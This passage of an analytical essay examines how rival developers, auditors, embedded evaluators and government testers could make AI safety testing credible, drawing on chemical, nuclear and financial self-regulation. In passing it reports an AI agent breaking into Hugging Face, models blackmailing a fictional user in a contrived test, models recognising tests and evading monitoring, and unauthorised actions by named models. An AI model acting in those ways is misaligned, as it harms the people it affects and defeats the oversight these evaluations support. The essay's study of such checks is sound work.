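| 10 | 3.1 |
| 27 | 4.0 |

A rival with one equally good model has only a 1 in 28 chance of coming top. The gain from having several versions shrinks if luck affects all their scores in the same way, for example because they all face the same unusually easy questions.

The operators of Chatbot Arena replied that their policy on private testing was public and open to every company. They argued that picking the best of several versions is a legitimate way to find a model people prefer. They said they publish a score only for the model a company releases, and that new votes after the release reduce any bias from luck. They also objected to some of the paper's figures and pointed out that the training experiment measured success with an automated test, not human voters.

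The reply is right that the best score isn't pure luck when the versions differ in quality. Suppose their true quality varies with a standard deviation of 2 points, the same as the standard error. The best of 27 will score about 5.7 points above the average version, and about half of that is real improvement, while the rest is luck that would disappear on a fresh test. But the companies that could afford many versions still had more chances to find a better one and more data to learn from, and opening the service to everybody doesn't remove that advantage.

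A company might keep submitting versions of its model to a safety test until one passes. To limit this, the facilitator can set the same maximum number of entries for everyone and publish how many each company used. If a company chooses among several versions, the tester should run the chosen one again on new questions and publish only the second score. This keeps a lucky first result from inflating the published score, while still letting the company improve its model. Companies should also receive equal amounts of feedback, because they can use detailed test logs to train their models.

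### Letting the developer respond and publishing

OpenAI and Anthropic exchanged results before they published, to reduce the chance of serious misunderstandings. This exchange lets the tested company point out a real mistake, such as software that its model can't use properly. It also lets a powerful company demand softer wording, request repeated reruns or delay the report until a newer model is out.

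The facilitator can allow ten working days for a response. The company may correct facts and ask for the removal of details that would help an attacker, but the tester decides what the report concludes. If the company identifies a fault in the test, the tester should fix it and rerun the affected part for every model, because rerunning only that company's model would give it an extra try.

A company's response to test results can be accurate and still distract from them. OpenAI's 2025 report repeatedly mentions that GPT-5 improved on the models Anthropic tested. That was useful information, but Anthropic hadn't run its tests on GPT-5. A joint body could publish such claims in a separate reply from the company and mark which ones the tester has checked.

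Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits*, summarising an investigation by Reuters in October 2026, reports that both companies had sought to restrict what independent auditors publish. Anthropic acknowledged that it approves reports from new evaluators, and OpenAI defended cuts as a way to protect confidential information. Some cuts are reasonable, since a report shouldn't explain how to exploit an unfixed weakness in a safeguard. But the company under test has an interest in calling an embarrassing result confidential. Someone with no stake in the company, whom all the members accept, should decide on each cut, and the report should include a rough description of what was removed.

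Members should agree on the publication date before the first run and promise to list every test they start, including those they abandon. Otherwise a company could support a test until it sees the scores, then claim the test was flawed. Gray Swan says it publishes every result, which is a good rule for a joint body too.

### Attempts at a second round

The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported in September 2026 that the companies had come close to another exchange. According to SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, a Korean account of the report, lawyers worked on a legally binding agreement early in the year. Fladgate dates the negotiations to September, but that seems to be when the news came out.

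AzerNEWS's *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic* reports that each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models and would have kept none of the other's data. It is unclear whether they signed the deal. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) says they abandoned it for unknown reasons, but bases this on another outlet's summary. Both companies declined to comment, so the safest conclusion is that nobody has publicly shown that a second round took place.

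The draft also excluded unreleased models, so even a signed agreement wouldn't have covered the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Testing only commercial models is easier to negotiate, but it leaves out models that developers use only in-house.

Musk proposed a much bigger programme of testing among rivals at a conference on 14 September. According to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*, he wanted it to include xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four leading Chinese companies. According to ABC Color's *Elon Musk llama a los gigantes de la IA a probar mutuamente* (2026), each company would run its own safety tests on all the others' models. Musk compared the current system to students marking their own homework. He admitted that testing by rivals might not be perfect, but thought it would make finding problems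 far more likely. He said his competitors hadn't agreed to it.

Ehsan quotes Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, as calling the proposal "the smartest safety idea in months". According to SBS, Altman has backed a different idea, proposed by Amodei, to place independent evaluators inside each company. That would avoid giving a competitor access, but it raises the issue of who pays and vets the evaluators.

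Musk's plan would take a lot of work. Eight companies testing each other would need 56 separate arrangements, and nine would need 72. OpenAI found the 2025 tests fairly straightforward to run. But Bowman and colleagues said close coordination takes substantial logistical work, and they expected it to remain a small part of their safety testing. A company with few specialists might have to examine eight models in the weeks before launch while also answering questions about its own.

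Ehsan raises two further objections. One is that a tester could use a model's answers to train a cheaper imitation, a practice called distillation. This risk is serious for unreleased models but smaller for commercial ones, whose answers any paying customer can already collect. Limits on the number of requests, separate testing teams and a ban on keeping answers would help. It would also help if an outside organisation ran a rival's tests and showed the rival only the scores and the worrying examples.

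The other objection concerns liability. Musk said that a company would face enormous liability if it released a model after a rival had raised a red flag and harm followed. This would give companies a reason to heed warnings, but Ehsan argues that it also gives them a reason not to join, since a company that nobody tests receives no warnings. The argument is plausible for a voluntary scheme, although a company's internal tests can produce similar evidence against it. Members could reduce the problem by agreeing on what counts as a red flag and requiring reproducible evidence for one. That would also stop a rival from raising one merely to spoil a launch.

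### Cross-evaluation or a consortium

A consortium can avoid most of these separate arrangements by testing every model itself. MLCommons, a non-profit whose members include large AI developers and chip companies, has the most experience of this. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes MLCommons's safety test for chatbots. The first full version covers 12 kinds of hazard, such as violent crime, child sexual exploitation and weapons. It has 24,000 prompts, half for practice and half kept hidden for the official test.

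A set of AI models evaluates the answers, and each chatbot receives one of five grades, from "Poor" to "Excellent". "Excellent" means that fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers break the rules. The other grades depend on how a chatbot compares with reference models, so it can get a respectable grade by being about as safe as they are. The test also uses only single prompts, so it would miss a model that gradually gives in over 30 turns, as some did in Anthropic's tests, or an agent that breaks into a computer.

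MLCommons also runs MLPerf, a set of speed tests for AI hardware and software, whose rules are useful for joint testing by rivals. Companies run the tests themselves, then inspect each other's submissions before publication and can object to any that break the rules. A "closed" division holds the model and method fixed so that results are comparable, while an "open" division allows more freedom. A safety body could copy the peer review and the two divisions, using the closed division for a common set-up and the open one for each developer's preferred set-up. It shouldn't copy the rule that lets companies withdraw an entry before publication, because a company could then keep an unsafe model out of the results.

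A common test is better than a cross-evaluation for comparing models and for checking whether they improve over time. But everyone knows roughly what it covers, and a committee may take months to add a test for a new danger. In a cross-evaluation, researchers can follow up anything strange they notice. For example, Anthropic's tests covered whistleblowing and bizarre behavior, which OpenAI described as less conventional than its usual priorities. A rival also has an incentive to search hard, unless the two companies have quietly agreed to go easy on each other.

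Bowman and colleagues favor a third approach, having developers publish their tests for anyone to use. This is cheaper, and small companies benefit most. But public questions can end up in training data, so Gray Swan keeps its questions private.

Hidden test questions have to be sent to the developer's servers if the model runs there, so the developer could save them during the first official test. The testing agreement should forbid this, and the body should replace some questions every round and compare scores on old and new ones. With 1,000 old and 1,000 new questions and a pass rate of about 90 per cent, the difference in scores has a standard error of roughly 1.3 percentage points. If the two sets are equally hard, a model that scores 5 points higher on the old questions was probably trained on them or on something very similar.

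Whoever controls the hidden questions has considerable power. If member companies write them, a large company with people on the drafting committee will know more about the test than a small one. A few employees of the body should therefore choose the final set from a much larger pool, and the system should log everyone who opens it. Secrecy also makes errors harder to find, so an outside reviewer should check a sample of the questions before each round. The body can publish the questions it retires so that small developers can practise on the same material as everyone else and critics can judge whether the test was any good.

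The most practical start for a new body with three to six members is probably a common test of perhaps 500 hidden tasks on one narrow risk, followed by two weeks in which each member can examine one rival's model freely. The facilitator should assign the pairs by lottery and change them every round. The pairs can form a circle so that no company tests the one that is testing it, which makes it harder for two companies to trade lenient reports.

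## Making the results believable to outsiders

Most people who need the result of a joint test took no part in it. A hospital choosing a chatbot or a minister drafting a law sees only the published report. They can't rerun the test without the model, the questions and a lot of computing power, so they have to decide whether to trust whoever ran it.

Outsiders can rely on a result if the evaluator is independent, has enough access, is competent, can publish what it finds, and leaves a record that others can check.

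### Why each condition is needed

Testing involves many small judgments, such as whether an odd answer counts as a failure, and an evaluator with a stake in the result will tend to settle doubtful cases in its own favour. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) therefore rules out evaluators who hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. But a company can also get a favourable result from honest evaluators by quietly commissioning several audits and publishing only the best one. If each auditor has a 20 per cent chance of missing a serious fault, there is a 49 per cent chance that at least one of three independent audits misses it. To prevent such "evaluator shopping", Anthropic has proposed a system that rates evaluators and assigns them to companies, according to The Decoder.

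An evaluator who can only send questions to a finished model learns how it answers, but not how the company trained it or what unreleased models do inside the company. Limited access can also make a bad result look good. In the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), the researcher Sayash Kapoor describes an AI agent that books a flight. A test that checks only whether the booking is right would pass an agent that made a serious mistake along the way, so the evaluator needs a log of every step.

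Competence is harder for outsiders to judge. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that in July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute criticised many tests for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers. The institute said that many of these tests relied on anecdotes, lacked control conditions and led to exaggerated conclusions. In a well-known example, Anthropic's researchers got models to blackmail a fictional user after closing off almost all of the models' other options. The researchers defend this as a way to find out what a model is capable of. That is reasonable, but a reader could easily mistake the result for a measure of how often models blackmail people. Another difficulty is that models sometimes recognise a test. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that even full access to a model's parameters and training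 logs doesn't solve this.

Outsiders can trust a clean report more when the evaluator is free to publish bad findings. Suppose 20 of every 100 models have a serious fault and an evaluator finds 16 of them. If it can publish everything, 84 models get a clean report, and 4 of those, or about 5 per cent, are faulty. If companies manage to turn half of the bad findings into clean reports, 92 models get one, and 12 of those, or 13 per cent, are faulty. A model with a clean report is then nearly three times as likely to be faulty, even though the evaluator did the same work.

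Finally, outsiders need a way to catch the evaluator's own mistakes. Scientists do this by repeating experiments, but that is rarely possible with a confidential model. Instead, the evaluator can keep complete logs, leave a sealed copy with a third party and publish a hash of it. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file, so a court could check two years later whether the copy is the original. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic names expertise, independence, access and freedom to publish as the things an evaluator needs. It doesn't name a checkable record, and without one the public has to trust the evaluator instead of the company.

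### The FrontierMath dispute

Undisclosed ties can damage trust even when nobody has shown that they changed a result. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems that it kept private so that models couldn't train on them. The best models solved less than 2 per cent. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25 per cent, and Epoch AI disclosed around the same time that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

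In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch AI complained online that many of the mathematicians who wrote problems for its FrontierMath benchmark hadn't known that OpenAI funded it. Some might have declined to take part if they had. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions, though readers had assumed that the company with the top-scoring model had never seen the questions.

Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, admitted Epoch AI had made a mistake. Its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch, and he said it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch AI then explained publicly who owned the problems and who could see them, and set aside about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI wouldn't receive.

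When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI ran the test itself, and the model scored about 10 per cent. OpenAI may have used a different version of the model, more computing power or a different set of problems in December, so the result doesn't prove that it cheated. But the earlier secrecy made these innocent explanations harder to believe. Disclosing the funding in November would have done Epoch AI little harm by comparison.

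A joint body can make its results more believable by stating at the start of every report who paid for the test, who wrote the questions and who had seen them beforehand. It should refuse any contract that stops it from naming a funder. A verbal promise not to train on the questions isn't enough, because outsiders can't read it.

### The scheme in *Frontier AI Auditing*

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for meeting these conditions. Outside experts with secure access to confidential information would verify developers' claims about safety and security, and judge the developers' systems and practices against recognised standards.

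An audit would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by the AI, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction. It would examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions, because a model can pass every test and still be dangerous if the company runs it internally without monitoring. Auditors could inspect the internals of models, review training processes and governance records, and interview staff. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement.

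Not every audit justifies the same confidence, so the proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What the auditor can do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Judge mainly one system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best existing practice, and the proposed minimum for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | See more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company | The proposed near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
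| AAL-3 | Take fewer things for granted and assess the full range of systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The levels would help a reader who sees two clean reports and doesn't know that one took ten days and the other three months. They also show how much trust is still needed. At the levels feasible now, an auditor can't rule out that a company is deceiving it about something important.

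Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire. A company may change its model, the software around it or its safeguards within days, so each finding would list the assumptions behind it and lapse when one of them stops being true. This would help a joint body, because companies might otherwise advertise its results long after the tested version was gone.

To protect their independence, auditors would disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms. People moving between auditing and the industry would have to wait before starting the new job. Brundage and colleagues also call urgently for alternatives to having the audited company pay. A joint body could offer one by collecting money from all its members and assigning the auditors itself.

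They concede that good auditors are scarce, that companies need stronger incentives to commission audits, and that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise. To address the last problem, they propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American non-profit that oversees the firms auditing listed companies. Congress created that non-profit in 2002, after accounting scandals such as Enron's, because the profession had policed itself badly. The government would approve the proposed body's standards, and the body could withdraw a poor auditor's accreditation. SAFA also wants to qualify auditors, but those auditors would examine its three founding companies, among others.

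Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that test AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and those organisations would gain from more demand for audits. The contributors also know better than most people what companies withhold. Their advice on access is probably more reliable than their view of how much auditing the industry needs.

### Evaluators inside the companies

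In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic on 12 September 2026 to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its training methods and its finished models. Banking supervisors sometimes work inside large banks in a similar way. Anthropic already publishes reports on its models that run to hundreds of pages, but Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Sam Altman called embedded evaluators a good idea and said OpenAI would adopt them too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

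Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group, and that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they examine. By that standard, Accenture wouldn't qualify. Its staff may still do good work, but criticising Anthropic could put the firms' joint business at risk as well as the evaluation fee.

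The non-profit METR followed on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to cut material in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly question those cuts.

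Anthropic is setting up three tiers of outside evaluators. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, examine a narrow question and need approval before they publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and don't need approval. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier, which gets the most access. An outsider should therefore find out which tier an evaluator was in before relying on its report.

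Even the top tier may be too small for the job. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell argues that six people can't audit a frontier developer and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Random sampling would help. If the team reads 300 logs chosen at random from 100,000 and finds no sign of a problem, it can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 logs contain one. But that could still leave almost 1,000 bad logs, so sampling is better for finding common failures than a single disastrous one. The evaluators also need to draw the sample themselves.

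OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out what each will do:

- **Apollo Research** is sending six people for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- **METR** will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed a broader study.
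- **Transluce** has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- **Goodfire** will study what happens inside the models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

These are credible partners, and thezvi welcomes the agreements because nobody forced OpenAI to sign them. But the agreements give evaluators much less access than an employee has. The evaluators have limited time at the company, can't read its Slack messages and can talk only to certain people. None of them has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, which was the main purpose in Amodei's proposal. Three safety researchers recently fired by OpenAI called the agreements a retreat from Altman's promise. They have a grievance against the company, but they had also worked with outside evaluators there.

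Apollo can't publish something it learned in conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule protects OpenAI against rumors and misunderstandings, but if an engineer tells Apollo that a team skipped a test, OpenAI can also keep the remark out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo is then allowed to say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, so readers should look for such statements. A joint body could improve on the rule by giving the developer a deadline of, say, ten days to respond, after which the evaluator may publish the remark as unconfirmed.

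### What METR could and could not see

METR's reports from autumn 2026 are unusually open about the conditions of its work. For its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had access through an ordinary API for ten business days and received no payment. METR wrote the first draft of the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. The evaluation examined how much the model might speed up AI research, but not whether Anthropic had complied with any particular threshold in its policies or whether the model was aligned.

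A much deeper investigation appeared on 5 November. METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, with access to extensive internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (uncertainty range 1.5 to 2.8), and that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The investigation covered several unreleased models, which outside testers would normally never see. Some of the evidence was weak, such as informal polls in which employees estimated that the best internal model made them 12 times as productive.

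Readers can't check the most important parts of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) because, according to METR, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that the missing material includes the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR could still publish its conclusion that it saw no significant bottleneck to further progress, but critics can't test the reasoning. This matters because METR says much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

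Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. It has an obvious commercial interest in this, but there is also a safety argument. A detailed account of how AI accelerates research could help competitors accelerate theirs, which is the danger METR was investigating.

METR handled the cuts well. It disclosed that they had happened, described all those that mattered for its conclusions, and included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also disagreed publicly with its host. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts Anthropic's view that catastrophic risk from its models in July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying that on her reading of the acceleration report,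 Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

METR writes that Anthropic could remove any non-public information from these two reports, whereas the terms Anthropic announced in October limit cuts to narrow categories. This is probably because the investigation began before the new arrangement. METR's next report should show whether the narrower terms make a difference.

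A joint body could reduce the remaining problem by appointing a second reader who took no part in the evaluation and doesn't work for a competitor. That person would read the full report and state publicly whether the unpublished evidence supports the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving full reports to boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators, but of these only the regulators are outsiders.

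### How much rests on METR

METR now examines Anthropic's research, risk reports and safety incidents. It also has an agreement with OpenAI and worked with Redwood Research to document the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Any blind spot at METR will therefore affect reports on two of the leading developers. METR can depend on a company without taking its money, because an evaluator without access has little to report. The Associated Press notes that Anthropic and OpenAI can limit evaluators' access or stop using them altogether. A joint body could have at least two organisations examine each developer and guarantee those organisations access for several years.

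If Beth Barnes, who runs METR, became a scientific adviser to SAFA, Barnes might help write the rules for METR and its competitors. Stepping aside only from decisions about METR wouldn't solve this, since a rule that shuts out a competitor also helps METR. The adviser on auditors' qualifications should not work for an auditor.

On 30 September, Capelouto and Gold (2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the FTC was investigating METR along with the two companies. NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs*, citing Reuters, says the agency was expected to examine METR as part of a broader inquiry that began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. According to AI Central, the FTC planned to compel testimony from METR and both companies.

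In October, an FTC spokesperson confirmed only the subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, while an unnamed source said that demands to third parties would follow, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. None of these reports shows that METR has received a demand or that the FTC suspects it of wrongdoing. METR may simply be a useful witness because it investigated several of the incidents.

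Any evaluator could be subpoenaed, and company staff may speak less freely if an investigator could later read the notes of the conversation. But a subpoena can also uncover evidence that a company kept from its evaluators. A joint body should tell its members at the outset that it will obey lawful demands, and how much notice it will give them. It shouldn't promise confidentiality that a court can override, or destroy notes to avoid handing them over.

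### Government testers

A government laboratory doesn't need the companies' money, and it can combine their information with secret intelligence about weapons and cyberattacks. But its independence depends heavily on the government of the day, as the record of the American testing centre shows.

In November 2024 the centre and its British counterpart published their first joint evaluation, of Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had tested before its release the previous month. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that the model completed 90 per cent of the easier cybersecurity tasks and 36 per cent of those at apprentice level. The two governments also disclosed that testers had got past the model's safeguards and obtained answers it should have refused, a finding that a company might have played down.

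Two years later, the centre has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and is much weaker. The Associated Press reported on 8 November 2026 that the centre receives $10 million a year, about one eighth of the British institute's budget. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute is now filling in. The centre has stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

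Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that the administration, which has largely left the industry to police itself, could alter or suppress findings. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, but only the critics' concern affects whether outsiders can believe the results. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice says treating model safety as a national security matter also encourages secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

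The UK's AI Security Institute is in a better position. With roughly $80 million a year, it can afford more specialists, and its criticism of scheming tests shows that it is willing to question its own field's methods. Its July 2026 cybersecurity evaluations also led to a public count of unauthorised actions by named models from Anthropic and OpenAI. But the institute is also part of a government, which may want to attract the companies being tested, and it relies on those companies' cooperation. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's agreements with both governments' testers as voluntary.

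A state tester is more useful as a check on a joint body than as a replacement for one. The body could ask the British institute to repeat 50 of its 500 tasks on each model and publish any large differences. The body shouldn't rely on one government, since a change of minister could end the arrangement. Developers and governments outside Britain and the United States may also want their own tester.

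### Scoring the possible testers

In the table below, 1 means a condition mostly fails, 2 that it partly holds, and 3 that it mostly holds. The scores are judgments based on practice up to December 2026. "Hired auditor" covers any outside evaluator the company chooses, paid or not. No joint body tests frontier models yet, so the scores for one assume that outsiders appoint its leader, it lists every test it starts, and a neutral person decides what to cut from its reports. Without those rules, it would score 1 for independence and probably also 1 for freedom to publish.

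A rival scores only 2 for independence because it may want to find fault, or may go easy in return for a lenient report on its own model. Its access is poor because the 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic covered only public models. The hired auditor's 2 for access averages METR's position at Anthropic and the narrower agreements at OpenAI. The British and American testers have separate rows because they differ so much.

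Adding up the scores in a row would be misleading, because a high score on one condition can't make up for a low score on another. For example, a company knows its own model better than anyone, but outsiders can't rely on what it chooses to publish.

| Tester | Independence | Access | Competence | Freedom to publish | Checkable record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company itself | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
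| A rival | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| A hired auditor | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| A joint body | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| State tester, UK | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| State tester, US | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

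## Making the standards bind

A developer whose model fails a joint test can fix the model, release it anyway, or leave the body. Its choice depends on the consequences of each option, which the members of a voluntary body set themselves when they write the rules.

### When a member fails, refuses or leaves

Refusing a test should carry a larger penalty than failing one. Suppose a company thinks its model has a 30 per cent chance of failing. If the penalty is 100 for failing and 20 for refusing, taking the test carries an expected penalty of 30, so the company will refuse. Companies with the most worrying models have the strongest reason to refuse. The body could list every refusal next to the other members' results. After a failure, it could give the company a fixed period to repair the fault and retake the test before any penalty applies.

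Competition law may not let the body block a release until a model passes, so it is safer to punish a company for hiding a result than for launching. The founding agreement can also allow the body to announce when a company leaves and any test that was under way at the time.

| Sanction | What it needs in order to work | How a company might escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Private warning | A senior person who takes it seriously, and a harsher step to follow | Ignore it |
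| Publication | Solid evidence, and readers who can act on it | Dispute the method, or launch a newer model |
| Fine | An enforceable contract, and an amount above the expected gain | Treat it as a business expense |
| Expulsion | Benefits that only members get | Leave first |
| Loss of insurance or customers | Insurers or buyers that insist on a pass | Cover its own losses, or sell to someone else |
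| Referral to a regulator | A regulator with the power to act, and permission to share evidence | Lobby the regulator |

A fine deters a company only if it exceeds the gain from cheating divided by the chance of getting caught. If a company earns an extra $40 million by skipping a test, and the body would discover this one time in four, the fine has to exceed $160 million. Few companies would voluntarily accept a fine that large. If the body would discover it four times in five, the fine only has to exceed $50 million, so better inspection can partly replace heavier fines. Members could also pay a deposit when they join, so that the body wouldn't have to sue to collect a fine.

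In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom studied communities that manage their own fisheries, forests and irrigation. The ones that lasted usually began with mild penalties and increased them for repeated or serious breaches. But the fishermen and farmers could often see when a neighbour took too much, whereas an AI developer can't see what a rival runs on its own servers.

### The chemical industry's programme without penalties

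After a gas leak at a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the American chemical industry's trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to commit to a set of environmental and safety codes. They assessed their own progress, and the association had no explicit sanctions for those that fell short.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, using data on about 3,600 American plants from 1987 to 1996. They compared the emissions that plants must report to the government, weighting each chemical by its toxicity and adjusting for each plant's size and line of business. Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to join the program, and members then improved more slowly than non-members.

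That doesn't prove that joining made companies worse. They chose whether to join, and the programme may have encouraged outsiders to improve too, which would make members look worse by comparison. But a later study, *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), tried to correct for the choice to join and still estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to comparable plants. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4 per cent a year between 1988 and 2001.

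The same two economists found the opposite for accidents, estimating in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) that membership cut them by about 3 per 100 plants a year, or 69 per cent. A likely reason is that an explosion damages the company's own plant, while much of the damage from pollution falls on the neighbours. If AI developers behave similarly, a body without sanctions could be good at preventing failures that embarrass or hurt its members but bad at preventing harm to everybody else.

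The association began to require certification by outside auditors in the mid-2000s, after the period covered by both pollution studies. The evidence on whether this helped is thinner, though research on other programmes suggests that outside audits can work. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) found that American plants certified to ISO 14001, an environmental management standard that uses outside auditors, reduced their emissions more than other plants did. But the results depend heavily on the auditors' incentives. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, found that auditors whom the plants chose and paid routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and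 rechecked some of their readings, the reports became more accurate and the plants polluted less. However, those reports also went to a regulator that could punish the plants, and a voluntary AI body can't count on having one.

### Nuclear power

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, and all of them belong to it. Roughly every two years, a team that includes staff from other operators spends about two weeks inspecting each plant and rates it. INPO keeps the ratings from the public but shares them with the industry's chief executives, who meet every year and know which plants were rated lowest.

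Two outside organisations give these ratings force. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, can shut a plant down. The operators' joint insurer considers INPO's ratings when setting premiums, so a poor inspection costs money even without an accident.

Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the standard history of INPO, describes how INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after finding that operators had slept on duty. INPO then wrote a scathing assessment for the board of the utility that ran the plant, and the utility's chairman and president soon left. INPO knew the plant well enough to identify the problem early, but its criticism had much more effect once the regulator had acted.

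American reactors ran at about 56 per cent of their capacity in 1980 and 88 per cent in 2000. This suggests INPO may have helped, since badly run plants have to shut down more often, but the figure measures reliability more directly than safety. The NRC also tightened its rules over the same period, and because every operator joined INPO, nobody can compare members with non-members. Both INPO and the NRC also missed corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor vessel's lid.

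Unlike most nuclear operators when INPO began, AI developers compete for customers. Most of those operators were regional monopolies, so they had little to lose by letting a neighbour's engineers inspect their plants. The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill raised this problem in *Deep Water* (2011), when it recommended a similar institute for offshore drilling. Oil companies worry that inspectors from rivals would learn their trade secrets, and AI developers have at least as much reason to worry.

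### How FINRA compels its members

FINRA, the body Hassabis took as a model, gets its power from a law that requires most American brokers that deal with the public to join a registered securities association. FINRA is the only such association, so a broker that leaves generally has to stop dealing with the public. More than 3,000 firms belong to it.

FINRA writes rules but must submit them to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency. The SEC publishes most proposals for comment and can reject them. FINRA's staff inspect firms and bring cases before hearing panels, which can fine, suspend or expel a member. In 2021, FINRA fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million. A firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

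FINRA's board must have more public members than industry representatives. Small firms elect three of the industry governors, medium-sized firms one and large firms three, so large firms can't fill all the industry seats.

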